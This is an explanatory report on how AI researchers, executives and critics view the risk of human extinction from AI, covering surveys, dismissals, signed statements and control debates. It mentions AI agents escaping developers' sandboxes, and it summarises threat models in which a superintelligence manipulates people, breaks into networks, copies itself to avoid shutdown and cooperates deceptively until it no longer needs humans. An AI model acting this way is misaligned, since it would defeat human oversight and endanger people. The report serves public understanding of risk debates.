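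*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 raised it and six lowered it.

| Earlier knowledge of the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
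|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | -4 |

Newcomers changed their answers most, which fits the idea that learning the argument raises concern. But if knowledge reliably raised concern, people who already knew the arguments well should have started out more worried. Before the event they were not significantly more worried than the others, and afterwards they tended to be less worried. The study also had no comparison group, and one of its two authors was the speaker. The audience answered again immediately, when they may have felt some pressure to agree, so it is unknown how many of the 29 would have given the same answer a month later.

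The high starting point is weak evidence of what experts think. Only eight of the 89 people were academics with research or teaching posts, in any subject, and half worked outside academia. The "expert level" label was self-reported and described how much people had heard or read about the arguments. They also had to assume, when answering, that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which AI Impacts had not asked researchers to assume.

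Most importantly, these people had chosen to attend an event about a book with that title. If just 1% of 100,000 people living near the university put the risk at 50% or more, that would be 1,000 people, several times the number who came. Before the event, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% agreed with the same statement.

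#### An experiment that could settle the question

A larger randomised experiment could separate the explanations. A team could recruit 600 AI researchers who do not know the safety concepts, paying them enough that even uninterested researchers take part. A third would spend several hours studying the case for extinction risk as its supporters present it. Another third would study the same case in neutral language, along with the best replies to it, and the rest would study an unrelated subject. The team would test what everyone had learned and record their estimates of the risk before the course, just after it and a year later.

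If knowledge raises concern, the researchers who studied both the case and the replies should end up more worried than those who studied something unrelated. If worried people seek out the knowledge instead, all three groups should end up about equally worried, however much they learned. If concern comes from adopting the supporters' framing, only the people who heard the one-sided version should become more worried.

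The result might also depend on how well the teachers explain the argument. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, some of whom criticised their own movement for relying on overly theoretical arguments, being insular, and putting people off with strange or extreme views. A sceptic who has heard only a poor version of the argument has encountered it but has not weighed it properly.

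Teaching experts the arguments would not end the disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses what leading optimists and pessimists said about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. These speakers knew the arguments, and they disagreed less about values than about cause and effect, predictions, and what intelligence and control are. Field's survey also suggests this, because the belief that AI will be a tool is a prediction that someone can still hold after reading all the safety literature.

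### The divide between companies and universities

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They asked about AI systems that contribute meaningfully to building more advanced AI, which could lead to an intelligence explosion. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

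Their main reason was that it would speed up every other danger, and that governments and scientists would struggle to keep up. Six mentioned the risk that power would concentrate in whichever company or country achieved it first. The 20 took seriously a step that the extinction argument often relies on, though not all of them were predicting extinction. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself in this way. More, mostly academics, thought it possible but were not very worried.

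These proportions do not apply to AI researchers in general. The team invited 182 people, many because they had written about self-improving AI or presented at workshops on related subjects. Ten came through the team's own contacts, including a training programme for alignment researchers, and recommendations from people already interviewed. But the team also asked for names of people who might disagree, which probably made the group more varied.

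Most of the seven researchers then working at frontier AI companies saw a clear path to automating AI research by steadily improving existing methods. The nine academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles that only new ideas could overcome. A doctoral student argued that AI would struggle to produce the rare ideas that change a field, because even experts can't reliably tell in advance which ideas those are. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student, and one company researcher expected change to be gradual and visible.

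The two groups also differed in how much they had discussed the subject. Everyone at a frontier company described regular conversations about it at work, which they said colleagues and managers encouraged. Academics had often given it little thought. "I don't even think the majority of AI researchers even think about this problem," said one doctoral student. At least part of the divide among these researchers reflects whether they have encountered the argument.

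Each side had an explanation for the other's views. A researcher with experience at a frontier company said that staff there had seen one objection to AI progress after another turn out to be false. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises about AI, and to a culture in which, according to one professor, people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. Another academic said that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The more sceptical interviewees said that companies have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do, because they have to impress investors. A professor from China said that people there thought an intelligence explosion was years away, and that Chinese companies mainly wanted to make money from applications.

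Earlier studies did not find the same divide. Gates saw no clear difference in sympathy for the risk arguments between academia and industry in 2022, and the two groups had the same median in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. But most industry researchers in those studies did not work at frontier companies, which may have a different culture. Some interviewees also noted that people who already believe in rapid progress tend to leave universities for these companies. A study could measure this effect by asking researchers for their views before they join a frontier company and again a year later. Their views should shift after they join if working there changes people's minds, but should already match their new colleagues' views if the companies mainly attract believers.

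## Public dismissals by executives, investors and academics

Most people are more likely to have heard a well-known executive, investor or professor call the extinction argument mistaken, harmful, dishonest or silly than to have read a survey of AI researchers. People who claim that experts dismiss the risk usually cite such statements.

Some of these critics give reasons for rejecting the argument, for instance that AI will spread too slowly to overwhelm anyone. Some say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. That could be true even if the risk were high, so a critic who says it may think the risk is high or low. Others say the warnings are motivated by marketing, ideology, or a wish to burden competitors with regulation. Some ridicule the idea. Ridicule and claims about motives are closest to dismissal, because neither answers the argument. Many critics combine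 several of these criticisms.

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Ng, co-founder of Google Brain | June 2023 | Struggles to see "any meaningful risk for our extinction" | Rejection |
| Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | June 2023 | The idea that AI will decide to kill humanity is a "category error" | Reasons, motive, ridicule |
| Emily Bender, linguist | 2023 | Doomsaying distracts from surveillance, discrimination and data theft | Distraction |
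| Timnit Gebru, AI researcher | June 2023 | The warnings are a diversion by people who have invested in AI | Distraction, motive |
| Melanie Mitchell, computer scientist | April 2024 | Loss of control is "very unlikely and speculative" | Reasons, distraction |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists | April 2025 | AI is a "normal technology" that people can keep under control | Reasons |
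| David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI | October 2025 | Anthropic seeks "regulatory capture" through "fear-mongering" | Motive |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | September 2026 | "Absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" have made matters worse | Distraction, ridicule |
| Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia | September 2026 | There is a "0% chance" that AI will end the world by 2030 | Rejection, distraction, motive |
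| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | October 2026 | Has "zero concerns" about extinction | Reasons, ridicule |

### How firm the dismissals are

Ng's statement is the mildest. In his June 2023 letter *Existential Risk?*, he listed AI's benefits and said he did not understand how AI could lead to extinction, but he did not dispute any particular step of the argument that it could. He also said he respected Bengio and Hinton, felt an ethical duty to keep an open mind, and would talk to people who might explain the danger to him.

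Ng cited the Stanford computer scientist Chris Manning, who had described a large, quiet majority in AI that builds useful software and does not share the views of a loud safety crowd. The AI Impacts survey later that year suggests that Manning was partly right, since few respondents had a particular interest in AI risk. But the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or disempowerment, which shows that researchers can say little about the risk without dismissing it.

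Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote *Why AI Will Save the World* in the same month. His main reason for dismissing the risk was that AI is not alive and so has no wish to kill anyone. But the argument for extinction risk requires only an AI that pursues a goal effectively, whether or not it is alive or hates people. He also argued that every new technology sets off a moral panic, and compared the people who warn about AI to a doomsday cult. There have been such panics, including a fear that elevators would cause brain fever, but a record of mostly false alarms doesn't show that the warnings about AI are false.

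Mitchell gives a different reason. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that she told El País she doesn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing. This is a real objection to the claim that a highly intelligent system could have harmful goals. Those who disagree answer that a system could understand what people value without being motivated by it, as a successful con artist does.

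LeCun's opinion has not changed. In October 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that the supposed threat was "complete B.S.", because language models can't plan, reason or understand the physical world as well as a cat. Two years later he had left Meta and started AMI Labs. AI agents had also escaped their developers' control in several incidents, which LeCun blamed on leaks in sandboxes, the closed environments for running untrusted software, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. He may well be right about the cause, but a faulty sandbox would be at least as dangerous with a more capable system inside it.

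Huang has become much more vocal. He told the New Yorker in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work" and that he had never worried about it. In September 2026 a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Huang spent much of the month arguing against such predictions. He called them irresponsible and unscientific, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026). Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, quotes him as saying "Enough predictions" at a conference in San Francisco and adding that they "are hurtful". By October, Fortune was calling him the biggest foil to AI doomerism. But Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI*, also notes that Nvidia was stepping in to prevent further breaches by AI agents, so Huang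 does take some dangers from AI seriously.

Huang's "0% chance" referred to the world ending by 2030, as Revell (2026) makes clear in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*. The median AI expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament also put the chance of extinction by 2030 close to zero, at 0.02%, but gave 3% by 2100. Quoting Huang's figure without the date therefore overstates his disagreement with the experts.

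People have ridiculed the argument for at least a decade, but they usually give reasons too. In his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski called superintelligence "the idea that eats smart people", then went through the argument's premises one by one. He did not claim that people in the industry dismissed the risk. He thought a response was necessary because Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many Silicon Valley investors found the argument persuasive. Newport calls superintelligence a fairy tale, but also argues on technical grounds that "simply scaling" language models "won't be nearly enough" to build it.

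### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor set out the most developed alternative to the extinction argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor scientific breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor.

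Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if its abilities improve quickly. They argue that a new AI method affects the world in stages, and that each stage can only go so fast. Researchers first invent a method, such as the language model. Companies then turn it into products, people and businesses decide whether to adopt them, and organisations and laws slowly adapt. A hospital, for example, can't safely let an AI system treat patients until it has tested the system in practice, however well the system does in an exam.

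Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated their case that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They stress that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, which leaves many opportunities to intervene. They argue that an AI that improves its own design would still face the same external limits, such as regulation, slow experiments and a lack of access. They consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, because they think power over the world is what matters, and people gain it by using AI as a tool.

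Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control AI without aligning it. A bank does not need to know that every cashier is honest, because it limits what each one can take and checks the accounts. In the same way, a company could restrict an AI system's permissions and monitor its actions without being sure of its goals. They say this doesn't "even seem particularly hard".

The main reply comes from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users, not the most careful ones, determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may be slow to buy AI tools, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite another survey, in which only about 12% of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion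 on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The survey questions differed, but the gap between the results shows that the two sides disagree about how widely AI is already used, as well as about its future.

The first steps of the extinction argument would take place inside AI companies. These companies are lightly regulated, are very good at using AI and adopt their own models immediately, so slow adoption elsewhere, such as in hospitals, would not delay them. If AI can do their research, it may become far more capable before most of the economy has adapted to the previous version. The scenario's writers also think the need for data doesn't firmly limit how fast AI can improve, because a teenager learns to drive in far less time than a self-driving car, and future AI may learn as efficiently as the teenager.

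Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI was nowhere close to self-improvement, but acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved it. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) cites a METR assessment of Anthropic from November 2026. According to METR, the company's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and AI itself was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. This is some evidence of the self-improvement that Narayanan and Kapoor thought was remote, though it is not an intelligence explosion.

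They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, and both predictions can be tested. *AI is not normal technology* argues that results have already contradicted such predictions or soon will. If both prove wrong, AI could still spread slowly, but it would be harder to believe that human ability is near the limit of what is possible.

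Narayanan and Kapoor don't dismiss AI. In a later interview, Narayanan described a fairly near future in which chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI systems. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* asks how anyone could call that normal. Williams, who is sympathetic to this kind of scepticism, says its best arguments are about how fast and how far AI will go, not the direction.

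### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

Other critics accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence will arrive, and ask how it could kill everyone. In *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay in the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that one species can cause another's extinction by competing with it for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment. They argue that AI can't yet do any of these by itself.

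AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and data centres, so a superintelligent system would have good reason to keep people alive. It could do without them only if machines ran the whole supply chain, from mines and shipping to power plants and chip factories. Hunting people would require control of weapons capable of mass destruction. Changing the climate would require far more infrastructure, and "data centers do not build themselves".

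Each of these conditions is a checkpoint where people would see the danger growing and could stop it. For example, a government that planned to let an AI system launch nuclear weapons would first have to connect the system to them, and its citizens and other governments could object. Richards and colleagues support some research on extinction and do not call it impossible, but they deny that it should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

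They also dispute the comparison with species that humans have wiped out. In the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill three quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. This shows that intelligence isn't necessary for causing extinctions, but not that a great advantage in intelligence would be harmless.

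Swoboda and colleagues answer by separating the checkpoints before superintelligence exists from those after. They argue that a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into secure networks and store copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off. To intervene earlier, people would have to recognise that the next system was dangerous and then agree not to build it. Developers understand little about how their models work, and new abilities often surprise them. When a 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause, no leading AI company joined.

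The part of this reply about superintelligence assumes a system that can do almost anything, which the critics doubt. The dependence on human labour is a real obstacle, since even a very clever system could not immediately replace every miner and electrician, but it might only cause delay. A system that needed people for twenty years could cooperate for that long while companies automated the supply chain for profit. Opportunities to halt this process would protect people only if someone were willing to use them.

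Simpler versions of the argument are common. Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested in 2016 that humans would notice the danger and turn the computers off. By May 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk that could harm or kill very large numbers of people, though he worried mainly about misuse by criminals and hostile states.

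### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor made a third reasoned case in a July 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argued that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the risk, without claiming that it is low. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from the records of millions of similar drivers, and an astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion. Extinction by AI has no past cases to count and no established theory to calculate from, so estimates of it rest only on personal judgement.

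Cegłowski's talk gives a good example of the difference. Before the first atomic test, physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire, and they knew the laws of nuclear reactions well enough to be confident that it would not. Nobody can do a similar calculation for superintelligence.

A good forecasting record is weak evidence that someone can estimate the chance of very rare events, because accuracy scores hardly penalise errors about them. Suppose a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year and a forecaster says 1%. The estimate is 10,000 times too high, but the disaster will almost certainly not happen in the next ten years, so the forecaster's score will barely suffer.

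Richards and colleagues add that a tiny probability can justify almost anything if the harm is bad enough. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal damnation outweighs every earthly cost. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the calculation would always put extinction first, which is not how anyone sets priorities.

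The Pascal comparison works against someone who gives extinction a one-in-a-trillion chance and still wants to stop AI research, but not against someone who says 5%, because people routinely insure themselves against less likely disasters. Richards and colleagues also suspect that most AI researchers privately consider extinction remote, because they keep working in the field. That inference is weak, since many people who answered the AI Impacts survey gave a probability of at least 10% and were still publishing AI research.

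The broader objection, that nobody has a basis for these estimates, is stronger, and it is a good reason not to treat 5% as a measurement. But it applies equally to low estimates, including 0%. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong, and that people who cannot tell which may need to be more cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make society more resilient in any scenario, and warn that drastic restrictions would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Both sides accept the uncertainty but disagree about whether too little or too much caution would be worse.

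### Whether warnings distract from present harms

Critics who otherwise agree on little call talk of AI doom a distraction. In a June 2023 editorial, *Nature* told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Bender has repeated the charge since, including in *The AI Con* (2025), a book with the sociologist Alex Hanna. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (September 2026), Sinha complained that safety fears had taken over public discussion again, as they had about once a year since 2023, and that talk of superintelligence misdirects public concern. Marcus made a similar complaint that month.

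Ruberry (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’* that Huang also used the word "distraction", four days before Sinha's article. Calling AI fears a distraction can support opposite policies. Huang wants governments to rely on existing laws instead of new AI regulation, while critics such as Bender want them to restrain AI companies.

The best argument that concern about extinction distracts from AI's present harms is that attention and money are limited. Richards and colleagues note that a government can pass only so many laws in a year. Some measures may also conflict. Restricting the release of open models might make it harder for a dangerous system to spread, but could also make AI less transparent and strengthen monopolies.

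#### An experimental test

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested whether individual readers are distracted in this way. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

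The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in a single newspaper style so that style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

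If talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, those who read headlines about extinction should rate present harms lower than the control group does. The table shows how the two groups' ratings differed. The adjusted p-value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant.

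| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause catastrophe | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
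| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not consistently make them less concerned about present harms. Only the second experiment gave any support to the distraction charge, with a 0.42-point fall in concern about present harms that narrowly missed statistical significance. The fall did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

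The researchers do not seem to have been trying to defend warnings of extinction. When Hoes announced the results, she referred to "sci-fi doom", as *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* notes in an irritated tone. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

The experiments have important limits. Participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the public has seen such stories for years. They also rated the dangers separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another. A minister with one free slot for a bill, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to choose between dangers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and treats the effect on institutions, funding and regulation as an open question.

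Swoboda and colleagues point out that in September 2024 California's governor signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses. The researchers add that funding for groups working on AI ethics has continued while talk of extinction has grown. These examples show that governments did not stop dealing with present harms, but nobody knows what they would have done without the warnings. The team is not neutral, because one member works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

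The charge is weak evidence of what experts believe about extinction, whether or not it is correct. People who make it are only ranking problems, as were those who answered UCL's question about the greatest worry.

### Whether the people who warn have ulterior motives

Critics suspect several motives behind the warnings. Huang said AI leaders who predict doomsday "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). O'Sullivan (2025) argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that technology "prophets" present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Others say the warnings are marketing, a charge that became common again in September 2026.

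Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it encourages strict rules that large companies can afford to follow and small ones can't. LeCun has often made the same charge. He also objects to the ideas behind the warnings, and calls effective altruism "super toxic". Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that both the pursuit of AGI and the fear of it come from a group of ideologies with roots in eugenics.

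In late 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and Nvidia's value had grown about eightfold in two years. A journalist who compared public statements by these firms' leaders at the time found almost the opposite of the extinction warnings we would expect if such warnings served the technology industry as a whole. The table includes the main changes since then.

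| Executive | Public position |
|---|---|
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | "Not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast" (2023) |
| Tim Cook, Apple | Called for regulation when asked about extinction, but did not answer the question (2023) |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | Said the downside is that humanity at some point loses control of the technology (2023) |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid (2016), and saw no such risk from the next year's systems (2024) |
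| Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman | Called the fear of an AI overlord "overhyped" (2018), and thought AI more likely to save people than destroy them (2023) |
| Andy Jassy, Amazon | Praised AI's benefits in a letter to shareholders without mentioning extinction (2024) |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Had never worried about AI (2023), and gave a 0% chance of it ending the world by 2030 (2026) |
| Elon Musk, Tesla and xAI | Has warned of extinction for more than a decade, and supports calls to slow AI down (2026) |

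Apart from Musk, Pichai came closest to warning of extinction, but the interviewer took him to mean losing control of disinformation and fake images. At Microsoft, chief technology officer Kevin Scott signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, although Nadella had said he was not worried.

This is good evidence that the largest technology companies did not plan to frighten the public. It is weaker evidence about smaller companies that needed to attract investors and talented staff, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in their early years. A new company might gain from sounding powerful and dangerous, while an established one would mainly risk regulation.

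In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He had no AI company to advertise then, so he probably meant it. In November 2023, when OpenAI's products were in use around the world, he said "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and his September 2024 essay on AI's future did not mention extinction. He may have become more optimistic, or he may have found that discussing extinction was bad for business.

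By September 2026 his emphasis had changed again. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) reports that Altman, Amodei and Musk all supported calls to slow AI down, and suggests that their reasons may be self-serving. A slowdown could protect the companies already ahead, but it would reduce sales for Nvidia, which supplies the chips that AI companies use to train their models. In 2026, therefore, both the warnings and Huang's dismissal were consistent with the speakers' business interests.

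The capture theory also doesn't easily explain why Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's bill on catastrophic risk in 2024. A company that talked about extinction to get strict rules should have welcomed the bill. Perhaps the companies wanted only rules they could write themselves, or rules that would come much later, but then the theory becomes hard to test.

Critics of the warnings have motives too. In his book *Genius Makers*, the journalist Cade Metz gives a fairly direct account of one such motive. He describes a 2014 meeting at which Zuckerberg, with LeCun and other Facebook researchers present, tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings. According to Metz, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by moving into AI. Andreessen profits when AI companies grow, and LeCun's new company is a bet that the language models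 his rivals sell are the wrong approach. Academic critics have less money at stake, but a researcher who has spent years on algorithmic bias has a professional interest in keeping attention on it.

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly dismisses the concern for an unusual reason. According to several people who have heard him in private, he believes that AI could replace humanity but sees this as the next step in evolution, and considers attempts to prevent it "sentimental nonsense". If these reports are accurate, he would appear worried in a survey that collected only probability estimates, even though the outcome does not concern him.

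Motives can make a statement poor evidence of what the speaker believes, but they do not fully account for the disagreement. Mitchell doubts the risk and has no AI company to protect. Bengio, who has not joined a large technology company either, considers it serious. Richards and colleagues, who want much less public talk of extinction, think most researchers who raise the alarm are sincere.

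## Signed statements and public warnings by AI scientists

AI scientists who think the risk is serious have often made their case together in signed letters and short statements. A signature is better evidence than a newspaper quotation in one respect, because the signer has publicly agreed to a complete text, not just to the words a journalist chose to print. But a list of signatures doesn't show what share of the field agrees. Scientists who didn't sign may disagree, dislike the wording, worry about their employer's reaction, or be unaware of the statement.

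### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. The signatories asked every AI company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and wanted governments to step in if the companies did not act quickly. They warned of propaganda, lost jobs and "loss of control of our civilization", but did not use the word "extinction".

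Anyone could sign on the institute's website, and the number of signatures eventually reached 31,810. The signers included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and hundreds of researchers and people in the industry whom the institute had approached before publication.

A missing signature is hard to interpret. Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton did not sign the letter, but both signed a statement about extinction two months later. According to Fortune (2023), Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", while Hinton was avoiding criticism of any company because he still worked at Google.

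The signatures on the letter are also hard to interpret. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories for *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course, and heard from 37. Hardly any of the 37 had expected a pause, and most did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory admitted not having read it all. Respondents had signed to slow the field down, to get regulators and the public to pay attention, or to give cautious companies an excuse to wait. James Koppel, who did fear extinction, argued that even a 1% chance of it would be enough reason not to build anything more powerful than GPT-4.

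These 37 people chose to reply, so the proportions may differ among the other signatories. But their answers show that we can't assume everyone who signed accepted the extinction argument. Even Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, asked people to sign its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement reads "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and it ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't propose any policy. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that a long menu of interventions "dilutes the message", according to Techyes.

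CIO Dive reported that more than 300 people had signed the statement at its launch. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the two most cited computer scientists (Hinton and Yoshua Bengio), and people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning. Some Chinese professors of AI signed too. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, so the list is unlikely to contain many false names.

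Some of the signatories were not experts on AI. The center labels each one either "AI Scientist" or "Other Notable Figure", and the second group includes a climate scientist, a professor of constitutional law and Altman. A climate scientist's signature shows that the concern has spread beyond computer science, but it adds little to what we know about AI researchers' views.

No leader of Meta signed, and neither did anyone from Amazon or the AI company Hugging Face. Musk did not sign either, but he had signed the pause letter and has warned of extinction for more than a decade, so his absence does not mean he was unconcerned.

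The list shows that some serious AI scientists take extinction seriously, but not how many do. Even if AI Impacts had tried to survey all of the first 300 signatories later that year, they would have made up only 1.5% of the researchers it tried to reach. Yet more than half of the survey's respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Evidently, far more people can share the concern than sign a statement about it.

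#### Why the center wanted signatures

The Center for AI Safety said that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks from advanced AI. It hoped to open up discussion and to create *common knowledge* of how many experts were worried. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on.

Suppose six of the ten people in a laboratory worry about extinction and none of them mentions it. The director could learn this from an anonymous poll, but nothing would change among the staff if the result stayed private. If all six sign a public statement, each learns that the other five are worried and that those five know about them, so it takes less courage to bring up the subject at work.

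Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" and said that people in AI wrongly thought there were only "a handful of doomers", when many expressed concern in private. He had a cause to promote, but his claim of pluralistic ignorance is more plausible because so many eminent people signed so quickly.

Later signatures are weaker evidence than earlier ones. Once Hinton, Bengio and three chief executives had signed, a junior researcher risked little by joining them and may have gained from the association, so three hundred signatures shouldn't be counted as that many independent judgements.

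### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The statement doesn't mention extinction, but an introductory note on the same page lists it last among its concerns, after economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and threats to national security.

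Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the call for a prohibition. So did Prince Harry, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists no current head of a frontier AI company among the notable signatories. This is unsurprising, since several of these companies openly aim to build superintelligence, which the prohibition would prevent, whereas their leaders could accept the one-sentence statement of 2023 without changing their plans.

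The institute has given the number of signatures as 71,390 on one page and 134,015 on another. Both figures are much larger than the few hundred signatures of 2023, but they are weaker evidence of what experts think, because members of the public could sign and 5,000 of the names came from a campaign group's petition.

Signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, a scientist writing in Asia Times, called it a "short, unequivocal call for a global ban". Either reading is possible, because the prohibition works like a safety standard if scientists soon find a safe method that the public accepts, and is permanent if they never do. How a signatory views the statement therefore depends partly on how hard they expect alignment to be, which readers can't tell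 from the signature.

### The statement by company staff in July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early count found 1,171 signatories, and Willison later reported 1,324. The signatories wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, with "a real risk" that progress then outruns people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that work.

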